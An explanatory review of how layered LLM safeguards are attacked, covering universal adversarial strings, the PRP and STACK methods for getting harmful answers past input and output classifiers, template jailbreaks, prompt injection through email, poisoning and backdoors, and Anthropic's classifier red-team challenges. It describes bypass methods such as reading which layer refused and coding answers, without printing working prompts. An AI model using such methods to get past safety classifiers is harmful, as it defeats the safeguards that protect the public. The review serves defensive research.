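# How universal prompts, poisoned training data and adversarial fine-tuning defeat layered LLM defences

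## Layered defences and the three ways of attacking them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then writes text in reply to a prompt. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. A model can often explain things its developer does not want it to, such as how to make a chemical weapon, so developers train it to refuse such requests. Because some users still find wordings that get an answer, developers have put further safeguards around the model. The result is a layered defence, in which a harmful request must get past every safeguard to succeed.

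Engineers in other fields call this defence in depth and usually picture it with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarises the model, accidents normally happen only when the holes in all the slices line up.

The protected model is the language model that answers the user, and its refusal training is one layer of defence. Guard models are separate models that classify text as allowed or not. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. Some developers add an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the protected model's internal states instead of its text. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it can run commands or send messages through software tools, another layer can check each proposed action before it runs. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and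 colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that Anthropic and OpenAI guard Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with such pipelines, and they built their own open pipeline to break it layer by layer.

Published attacks on these defences take three routes. An attacker can find a prompt that works repeatedly, slip chosen examples into the data used to train part of the defence, or fine-tune the protected model through a customisation service that its provider sells.

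### One request through the pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues write the pipeline as a rule. Let $q$ be the request and $m(q)$ the protected model's answer. The input classifier gives the request a score $f_q(q)$ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the text looks more harmful. The output classifier gives the answer a score $f_r(m(q))$ on the same scale. The developer fixes a threshold for each classifier, $t_q$ and $t_r$. The user then receives

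$$\text{the answer } m(q) \quad \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \ \text{ and } \ f_r(m(q)) < t_r, \qquad \text{and otherwise nothing.}$$

In an example with invented scores, both thresholds are 0.5 and a user asks outright how to make a nerve agent. The input classifier scores the request at 0.97, so the system stops. The user then disguises the question as a chemistry exam, which lowers the score to 0.3, and the request reaches the protected model. If the model refuses, $m(q)$ is a polite refusal, which the output classifier scores near zero, and the user sees it. If the model complies, the output classifier scores the recipe at 0.9 and the user gets nothing.

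McKenzie and colleagues judge whether an attack succeeded by comparing each answer with the user's original request, since a reworded request may produce a harmless answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's version of the design, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the output classifier the answer without the request, because a passage in the request that fooled the input classifier might also fool the output classifier. A classifier that waits for the whole answer makes the user wait, so theirs rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off once the score crosses the threshold.

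### Universal, transferable, and effective against every layer

Three properties of an attack are easy to confuse. An attack is universal if one fixed text or strategy works across many requests or tasks. It transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was built against. To defeat a layered defence, the same text has to get past every layer.

Universality matters most for serious misuse. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards and draws out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of queries in some domain. They reason that an untrained person who wants help with a long technical process needs many correct answers in a row and cannot check any of them, so one lucky answer is of little use.

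None of the three properties implies another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 100 harmful requests. A reusable attack, which appended one fixed string to every request, succeeded in 32% of attempts against the bare model, but a filter that flags improbable text blocked every prompt containing the string. Alotaibi and Ahmed also composed fluent prompts separately for each request, so these were not reusable. The filter let all of them through, but the guard model blocked 96% of them.

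Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target model itself, from transfer attacks, which are built on another model. A string that works on every request to one model could still fail on every request to a competing model.

### Who attacks whom, and when

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in data that the model reads, and the model follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack violates, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak, usually to obtain harmful content, and the user's in a prompt injection, usually to steal data or trigger an action.

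This difference determines which layers could help. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. An input classifier that reads only the user's request will find nothing harmful in it, and the summary may be harmless too. The harm comes from forwarding the files, so a useful layer must check the incoming email or the proposed action.

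Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both attacks at the time of use. In terms of the formula, the attacker chooses $q$ or, with an injection, part of what the model reads along with $q$, and changes nothing else. Attacks on training change the functions. Poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what the trained model does. If the poisoned data is used to train a guard model, $f_q$ or $f_r$ changes, and a harmful text that used to score 0.9 may score 0.1, while the threshold stays the same. If it is used to train the protected model, $m$ changes. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger.

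Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a model, usually through a provider's service, to defeat its safeguards. It too changes $m$, but it does not change the provider's classifiers. The attacker therefore needs the model to answer harmful requests while the scores of the prompts and answers stay below both thresholds.

Attacks on training and attacks during use can overlap. A backdoor needs someone to plant it during training and someone to supply the trigger during use, and the trigger may well arrive by prompt injection.

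### The arithmetic of layering

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the argument for layered defences in its simplest form. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each layer misses it.

Suppose three layers miss 10%, 20% and 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so ten of 10,000 harmful requests get through. If the layers instead share blind spots, so that the other two also miss everything the best one misses, the joint rate is 5% and 500 get through. Testing each layer alone would not reveal the difference, because the individual miss rates are the same in both cases.

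For two layers that receive the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate in between. If the layers miss with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2} \ \text{ is the standard deviation of layer } i\text{'s misses.}$$

Layers that miss 10% and 20% jointly miss 2% when $\rho$ is zero. A correlation of only 0.25 raises that to 5%.

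Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how correlated real layers are on 560 agent actions that a gate should block. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A list of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent layers. Yang also expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would do equally well. When any case passed up to a human counts as a miss, the two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.86 and 2.09.

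Yang's data suggest, but do not quite establish, that models resemble one another and fixed rules do not resemble models. Some actions are hard for any judge, and this shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the coupling between judges, depending on how Yang measured it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises against using a model to guard itself, which fits the same explanation. More practically, a layer's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to the stack. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stacks of three judges were already catching every additional action it caught.

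The phrase "shared blind spots" can also mislead, because two layers can fail on the same request without ever failing on the same text. One wording can get past the filter and another past the guard model, while neither gets past both. Testing layers separately therefore cannot establish how well they will work together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model from their stack and combined their separate results for the other six layers, they predicted that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests. An attack on the six layers together succeeded on 57%. The best single layer of the six let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the predicted 18.

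Repeated tries also raise a small chance of success. At 0.1% per try, 1,000 independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, which is 63%. This figure is again illustrative, and it assumes that every request is equally easy to obtain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead give each request its own chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes some requests that succeed on almost every try and a large share that never succeed in 100. Suppose that one request in a hundred works on a tenth of tries and the rest never work. The average is still 0.1% per try, but 1,000 tries at each request obtain about 1% of the requests, not 63%. Repetition then works well for an attacker who will settle for any harmful answer, but probably not for one who needs a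 particular answer.

So far the miss rates have stayed fixed while the attacker tried harder, but a good attack raises them. Suppose an attack raises the three miss rates from 10%, 20% and 5% to 80%, 90% and 85%. Even with independent errors, the joint miss rate is then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 61%, which is higher than the 20% that the weakest layer missed on its own before the attack.

Movements of that size do occur, at least for single defences, so a miss rate applies only to a particular layer facing a particular attack. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, one at a time, with adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Original evaluations had put attack success near zero for the majority of them. Two of the defences, which try to keep an agent's attention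 on its user's instructions, let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed prompt injections but more than 95% of adapted ones. The attacker does not always need great effort. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study admitted 3% of attacks from a search that recombined stock sentences and 19% from one in which another LLM rewrote the request, although the second search had about a thirtieth of the budget.

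### What the attacker can see and touch

An attacker with white-box access has a model's weights and internal scores, and can calculate which change to a text would lower the harm score. Black-box access means the attacker sees only the system's responses. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether a service returns probabilities along with its text or only the text. An attacker can use the probabilities to tell whether a failed attempt came close.

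McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three situations, based on how well the attacker can tell the layers of a defence apart. With separable access, the attacker can run each component alone. Anyone who could run the target's bare model would have no need to defeat its classifiers, but some providers sell their moderation classifier as a separate service, and an attacker may have full access to a similar pipeline elsewhere. With semi-separable access, the attacker must send requests through the whole pipeline but can work out which layer blocked them. A fixed refusal message may reveal the layer, and so may the response time, because the pipeline responds sooner when the input classifier stops a request. With inseparable access, the attacker learns only that the request failed.

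An attacker who can see which layer blocked each request needs far fewer tries to get past them all. Suppose each of three layers independently lets through one candidate text in a hundred. The attacker can then work on one layer at a time and get past all three in about 300 tries, provided that the three solutions still work when combined. Without that information, the attacker must find a text that passes all three layers at once, and only about one in a million does.

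When the target reveals too little, an attacker can instead attack a proxy, a system they control and have white-box access to, and hope the attack transfers to the target. The provider then doesn't see most of the failed attempts. This matters if the provider uses batch-level monitoring, which looks for attacks across many requests or a whole account instead of in one exchange.

The remaining kinds of access involve training. Someone who can influence the training data may control only a few examples and may never query the finished model. A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies a whole training set and can then use the resulting model, usually without seeing its weights. Such a customer can know very little about the protected model and still have a good deal of power over it.

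### Reading a success rate

Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack achieves its stated goal. The ASR means little on its own, because a classifier that blocks all requests, including harmless ones, reduces it to zero.

The arithmetic above omits the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a classifier blocks. The miss rate it uses is the false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through. Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks an input reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Adding layers also raises the false positive rate, because any single layer can block a harmless request. If three layers each block a different 2% of harmless traffic, the stack blocks 6%.

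In practice, the share of harmless requests refused can be far higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. No layer by itself brought refusals above 39%, but the full stack refused 83%. Some of those refusals came from layers interfering with one another, since the stack refused 23 prompts that every layer accepted on its own. The rate also depends on the choice of harmless text. An activation probe set to block 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of these prompts. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly. Sharma and colleagues report that their deployable classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real Claude traffic, whereas McKenzie and colleagues let every pipeline they tested refuse 15% of a set of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high and favourable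 to the defender.

The number of tries matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack had scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first figure counted a request as obtained if the best of 392 answers was harmful. The second rested on a single answer. A request that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 with a probability of 98%, so the comparison could not show which attack was better. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with no jailbreak at all. Taking 50 answers to each at a very random setting, they obtained at least one success on 83% of the prompts. (Some of those prompts, they note, were not really harmful.)

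Allowing more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In tests by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack trailed another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Other studies measure reliability instead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successful only if all of several tries succeed, so its success rates fall as the number of tries grows, whereas the usual rates rise.

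Finally, a judge, usually another LLM, has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. The reported success rate is 60% on the system where the judge's errors are mostly false alarms, and 46% on the one where they are more often misses.

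## STACK: breaking a filter pipeline one layer at a time

Reusable attack strings are older than chat assistants. When most language models classified text or extracted answers from passages, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short string that would cause the same error when attached to any input. They called these strings triggers, but unlike backdoor triggers, they are not planted in training data.

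The search starts from a filler string and replaces its words step by step. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which replacement would do most to cause the intended error. It averages that estimate over a batch of inputs, so it favours words that work on all of them. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy on true cases from about 90% to under 1%, even on a model that the search had not used. Wallace and colleagues saw this as a security risk because, although finding a string takes white-box access to some model, anyone can then copy and use it.

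Four years later, Andy Zou and colleagues applied this kind of search to chat models with refusal training, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, GCG, adjusts a string at the end of a harmful request until the model answers. GCG is much less effective when a guard model checks the answer. In *PRP* (2024), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues built GCG prompts on small open models and sent them to a larger one, Vicuna-33B. The prompts succeeded 90% of the time on the bare model and 16% once a second LLM screened its answers. They overcame the refusal training, but the answers were still plainly harmful, so the second LLM could catch most of them.

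### PRP and the repeated string

An output classifier receives only the protected model's answer, which the attacker does not write. PRP therefore gets the model to write the attack into that answer.

The method needs two things. One is a universal string $s$ that brings the output classifier's score below its threshold when it stands in front of any answer $r$. The other is an opening passage $\pi$ that makes the protected model begin its answer with $s$ and otherwise answer as before. In the notation of the previous section, with a dot to join two texts, the conditions are

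$$f_r(s \cdot r) < t_r \quad \text{for every } r, \qquad \text{and} \qquad m(\pi \cdot q) = s \cdot m(q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Together they give

$$f_r(m(\pi \cdot q)) = f_r(s \cdot m(q)) < t_r.$$

Any request $q$ that already drew a harmful answer from the bare model will now get that answer past the guard. The attacker can also solve the two problems separately, which makes the search feasible. A gradient search on the whole system is difficult because the guard needs a finished answer, and gradients do not pass through the word-by-word choices a model makes when writing one.

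In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and they conflict. A longer string misleads the guard more reliably, but the protected model copies it less accurately, so strings of moderate length did best.

Adding PRP raised the success rate of GCG prompts against the guarded Vicuna from 16% to 59%. Mangaokar and colleagues got almost the same result, 55%, when the search could use only the guard's output probabilities, not its gradients. PRP also raised the success rate of a second family of prompts, which rely on persuasion, from 64% to 92%. This exceeds the 88% they reached with no guard at all, apparently because PRP's opening passage also makes the model more likely to comply. But PRP cannot make a prompt work if it fails on the unguarded model. GCG never worked on Llama 2 70B, and its success rate stayed at 2% or less with PRP.

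These rates are probably too high, because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful, but the difference PRP made is too large for that rule to explain. PRP had a similar effect on Llama Guard, Meta's purpose-built guard model, which let through 48% of answers from a model with little safety training without PRP and 91% with it.

Mangaokar and colleagues did not test an input classifier, which could have stopped the attack because PRP disguises neither the string nor the harmful request in the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues make this point and start from it. To defeat both input and output filters, an attacker must send a prompt that looks harmless to the input filter but contains what is needed to mislead the output filter.

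### The test pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI or the UK's AI Security Institute, used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B as the protected model. They compared six guard models, using each one to classify both inputs and outputs. Every guard had to be smaller than Qwen3-14B, because a provider must run its guards on all traffic.

Four of the candidates were existing guard models. The other two were general chat models that the team gave written instructions and two worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. These two models answer yes or no when asked whether a text is dangerous, and the relative probability of "yes" is the score.

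The harmful requests came from two collections. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation, and many of them have an innocent reading. ClearHarm, which members of the same team compiled, contains requests for help in causing harm with weapons. It excludes any request with a legitimate use, so a model that complies has given dangerous help.

The most effective existing attack was PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), in which an LLM rewords the request using persuasion techniques, such as appeals to evidence or expert authority. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 40 rewordings produced a harmful answer.

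| Guard model on both sides | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3, few-shot | 33% | 1% |
| Gemma 2, few-shot | 12% | 0% |

Gemma 2 with a good prompt beat ShieldGemma, which Google had made by fine-tuning the same model for this task. This may be partly because the prompt suited the attack. It includes an instruction to ignore any purpose the user claims, and its example of a harmful request is presented as an academic exercise, much as PAP would present it. The match between prompt and attack cannot fully explain the result, because the Gemma pipeline also held two quite different attacks to 0% success on both collections.

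Each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate that favours the defender. McKenzie and colleagues split these refusals as evenly as possible between the two classifiers. In the Gemma pipeline, the thresholds were 0.047 for requests and 0.011 for answers, so a score of just over 1% was enough to block an answer. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because some of the harmless requests came from a collection that models often refuse by mistake.

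### One attack for each layer

STACK, short for staged attack, builds a prompt from three parts. The first is a fixed string that lowers the input classifier's score. The second makes the protected model begin its answer with another fixed string, which misleads the output classifier as in PRP. The third is the harmful request, reworded persuasively to get the protected model to answer. Only the rewording changes from one request to the next.

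The team developed the parts in sequence. They produced the rewordings first, because PAP needs no feedback from its target. Then they searched for the string that would get requests past the input classifier. With black-box access, they learned only whether the classifier had blocked each request. One result gives very little information, but trying the same string on a whole batch gives the proportion of requests that get through. A search can make small edits to the string and keep those that raise this proportion.

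The search for the string against the output classifier had to come last, because a request that the input classifier blocks produces no answer for the output classifier to score. Qwen had to write an answer in each trial, so this stage took 436 of the 507 hours that the searches ran on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. McKenzie and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,000, not counting the considerable cost of earlier experiments.

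The scores for one question about chemical weapons show what each part contributes:

| Version of the request | Input score (threshold 0.047) | Output score (threshold 0.011) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Reworded by PAP | 0.9998 | 0.9964 |
| Full STACK prompt | 0.0141 | 0.0019 |

The plain request has a low output score only because Qwen refused it. Rewording the request got Qwen to answer, but did not get past either classifier. With both strings added, a harmful answer passed the whole pipeline.

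STACK reached an ASR of 71% on ClearHarm, where PAP alone had scored 0%. As before, a request counted as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked. The standard for a harmful answer was much stricter than in the PRP experiments. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful only if it did not refuse and received full marks for being both specific and convincing. A convincing answer about weapons may still be wrong, and the score would not always reflect that.

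The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks, which the team selected from 80 separate searches. A real attacker can also keep the best of several attempts, so the figure is a reasonable estimate for a persistent attacker, though someone who ran the search once would probably do worse. On the other hand, the settings in the appendix indicate that the team ran these searches on StrongREJECT requests, so the strings worked on a kind of request they had not been tuned for. The method also worked on other protected models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Qwen, with an ASR above 30% in the worst case.

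### Knowing which layer blocked a request

STACK in this form needs semi-separable access, meaning that the attacker can tell which layer stopped a request. That knowledge reduces the number of tries and guides a search that improves a string in small steps.

Suppose one candidate string gets past the input classifier half the time and another never does. If the output classifier then blocks every answer, both strings have an ASR of 0%. An attacker who sees only the final result cannot tell which string is better, but one who knows that the first string reached the protected model can keep it and improve it. The Gemma pipeline looked secure because its ASR was 0%. If it had also concealed where each request failed, attackers could not have used this kind of search against it.

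A single layer can deprive a search of feedback in the same way if it blocks every attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues tried their search on Claude Opus 4's input classifier, the search made no progress until they found a partial bypass by hand.

Their main recommendation is therefore to make all refusals look alike. The protected model could write the refusal even when a classifier did the blocking, so that the wording wouldn't reveal which component blocked the request. Response times would also have to match. The provider could achieve this by running blocked requests through all the remaining stages, but it would then pay to generate answers that nobody will read.

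Hiding which layer blocked a request is also difficult when the output classifier cuts off an answer while the model is still writing it, as the one built by Sharma and colleagues does. An attacker who sees an answer stop halfway can infer that the output classifier stopped it. The provider could withhold each answer until it was complete, but that would bring back the delay that the design avoids.

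An attacker who learns nothing from the target can still develop the strings on a proxy pipeline, so uniform refusals don't prevent this attack. A version of STACK that used a proxy reached a 33% success rate. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers not to publish their guard models or closely related models, or offer the guards as separate moderation services. They also suggest training guards on private data or starting from a non-public base model, so that an attacker's proxy will resemble the guards less.

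The team did not test any of these remedies. The 33% figure gives a rough idea of what an attacker might still achieve against uniform refusals, but it comes from a search that cost about $30, so a more determined attacker could well do better.

The test pipeline also had no batch-level monitoring, and the stronger version of STACK is easy to notice because its searches send harmful requests to the target in bulk. McKenzie and colleagues say that in their trial on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have closed their account over the volume of requests if it had not approved the work. A provider that closes such accounts quickly could interrupt the search before it finishes, unless the attacker can keep opening new ones.

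### How the parts interfere

PAP succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests when Qwen had no classifiers around it, and STACK succeeded on 71% when it did. Most of this 28-point gap seems to come from STACK prompts working less well on Qwen itself, rather than from the classifiers. When the team sent STACK prompts to Qwen without classifiers, the prompts still did worse than PAP, and for the best pair of strings, adding the classifiers made little further difference.

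The strings made some of Qwen's answers less helpful or off topic, because Qwen had to ignore one irrelevant string, copy another exactly, and still answer the question at the end in detail. The string meant for the output classifier may also set off the input classifier, since it has to appear in the prompt for Qwen to copy it. The search counted all these cases as failures, but the four finished attacks still differed widely in ASR, even though the parts of each worked well separately.

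Defenders should not count on this protection. McKenzie and colleagues tuned each part mainly for its own layer, with little attention to its effect on the other layers. They propose that future versions score the parts together, which would probably recover some of the loss. DualBreach, an attack they describe as concurrent work, already optimises a prompt against the classifier and the protected model at the same time, but it needs a proxy for the classifier.

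### What the pipeline lacked

Every output classifier in the experiment received the complete answer. A streaming classifier, which scores the answer as it appears, would process the harmful text before it reached a misleading string at the end. That would defeat the proxy version of STACK, which worked only with its string at the end. The version that reached 71% puts its string at the beginning, so this argument does not apply to it, but the team did not test it on a streaming classifier. Streaming also gives the attacker a new opportunity, because the opening of a harmful answer may reach the user before the classifier stops it, and a patient user might assemble a whole answer from such fragments.

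The guards were also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters each, and most did poorly even against ordinary attacks. The pipeline also lacked the kind of filter for improbable text that stopped fixed strings in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, so the 71% does not show whether STACK's strings would get past one. McKenzie and colleagues expect their general conclusions to hold for stronger pipelines. Their attacks on the deployed defences of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 give this some support, though those attacks used the layer-by-layer idea rather than STACK as described here.

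### One template for all layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, approach the same problem with a template built from published jailbreak techniques. Their method, UNI-ATTACK, does not use feedback about individual layers or search for strings. It first sorts the techniques by the layer each one targets. An auxiliary LLM condenses each technique to a single sentence, and the method discards any that loses more than half its effectiveness. The LLM then merges the rest into a readable template and rewrites it until it beats every original technique in a pilot test. To attack, the user inserts a harmful request into the template and sends it once.

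On 520 harmful requests, UNI-ATTACK had an average attack success rate of 87% across eight commercial models, ranging from 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 99% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures show that the template works on many models, but they are weak evidence about layered defences. Wang and colleagues could not see the safeguards around these models and assumed that they follow the usual pattern. They list no filter outside the model for four of the eight, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest success rate.

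A smaller experiment bears more directly on layering. UNI-ATTACK scored 98% against a version of Llama 3 8B without safeguards, and 60% against a Llama 3 stack with a keyword filter, safety alignment and a refusal policy. Scores fell far more for attacks that rely on a single technique. One that hides the request in a cipher fell from 93% to 1%, and one that wraps it in nested stories fell from 72% to 11%. A prompt that combines several techniques may therefore work better against several safeguards.

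The experiment is still a much weaker test of a layered defence than STACK's. Wang and colleagues name the three safeguards but do not mention a guard model, and they do not give separate ASRs for each layer. They also report no false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how strict the safeguards were. Their criterion for success is looser than STACK's too. An answer counts if either a toxic-language detector or an LLM judge flags it, so an offensive but useless answer could count.

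The claim that UNI-ATTACK uses far fewer calls than its rivals needs a similar correction. The reported number of calls per success is one divided by the ASR. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, 1/0.3557 gives the reported 2.81 calls. This figure leaves out the calls used to build and refine the template, whereas the counts for two of the rival attacks include their searches. An attacker who reuses one template thousands of times can spread those extra calls across many attempts, but the reported comparison still overstates UNI-ATTACK's advantage.

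Wang and colleagues recommend building safety checks into the model's reasoning, so that it first works out what the user really wants and then checks whether that is harmful. They did not test this defence, and their results support it only slightly. UNI-ATTACK succeeded on 87% of requests to DeepSeek's reasoning model and 99% of requests to its ordinary chat model. The gap was smaller for Google's models, at 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and 99% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

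## Constitutional Classifiers against human and automated attackers

McKenzie and colleagues built their test pipeline from small open guard models. Anthropic has published much more about the guard models that protect Claude. It has described how it makes them, paid outsiders to attack them, and rebuilt them after finding weaknesses. A British government team has also broken them with an automated search.

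### From written rules to trained classifiers

A Constitutional Classifier starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to block and which to allow. The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues wrote, for example, lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. Listing allowed content helps keep a classifier from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

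LLMs then write most of the training data. A model without refusal training produces requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. The team expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and it adds harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases of misuse. This reliance on training data also exposes such classifiers to poisoning.

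The team fine-tunes one LLM on this data as the input classifier and another as the output classifier. The output classifier receives the answer without the request, so a user could set up a private code in the request and get a coded answer that looks innocent on its own. The team therefore also trains the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code.

The output classifier must also score an answer before it is complete, although each training example has only one label, which applies to the whole text. Let $\sigma(z_t)$ be the harm score after token $t$. During training, Sharma and colleagues compare the label with

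$$p_T = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T) + \omega \max_{t \le T} \sigma(z_t),$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start, only the current score counts. By the end, the highest score so far counts, which matches how the classifier works in use: once it has stopped an answer, it cannot take the decision back. A single false alarm early in a harmless answer then counts as an error at every later token. The team does not train on the maximum from the beginning because only the highest-scoring token would receive a correction, which can make learning unstable.

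### The prototype and the usable version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype in which both classifiers and the model they protected were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, they invited 405 people to red-team it, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. About 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an LLM grader judged that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

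None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers that matched the full detail of the unprotected model's. The test is usually described as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate based on usage logs and calibrated with participants' own reports. The estimated average was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

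The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. But the attackers' partial successes probably overstate what they obtained. Many of the best reports came from attackers who exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until little of the harmful request remained or by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention many of the items on the grader's list.

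One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low because, in many of the prompts, participants had changed the question's meaning to get past the classifiers, so even the model with no safety training gave little harmful detail.

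Sharma and colleagues then built a version that a company could afford to run. It used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, and had a much longer list of allowed content. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

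The drop from 86% to 4.4% is large, and the test included techniques absent from the classifiers' training. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so an attacker could not revise one after it failed. The strongest evidence from human attackers applies to an unusable prototype, not to the usable version measured in this test.

### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a version of Claude protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

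Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four, a two-person team, had a fully universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case that needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last question, parts of the answer in the prompt. The other two got answers to every question, but their methods were not general enough to meet the contest's definition. The successful strategies included role-play, replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, and having the model write in code. The last two exploit an output classifier that receives only the answer.

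Anthropic estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. In all, 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. In normal service, Anthropic could also update the classifiers and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them, but it did neither during the challenge. However, the prizes were small and participants had only a week. The first complete successes came near the end, so a longer contest might well have produced more.

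### What the second version changed

In January 2026, an Anthropic team that included several of the same people published a redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with two kinds of attack that still worked on the old design. A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text and has the model put them back together. An output obfuscation attack has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has read the request can understand it.

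Both kinds of attack make the protected model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team more than the average loss, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

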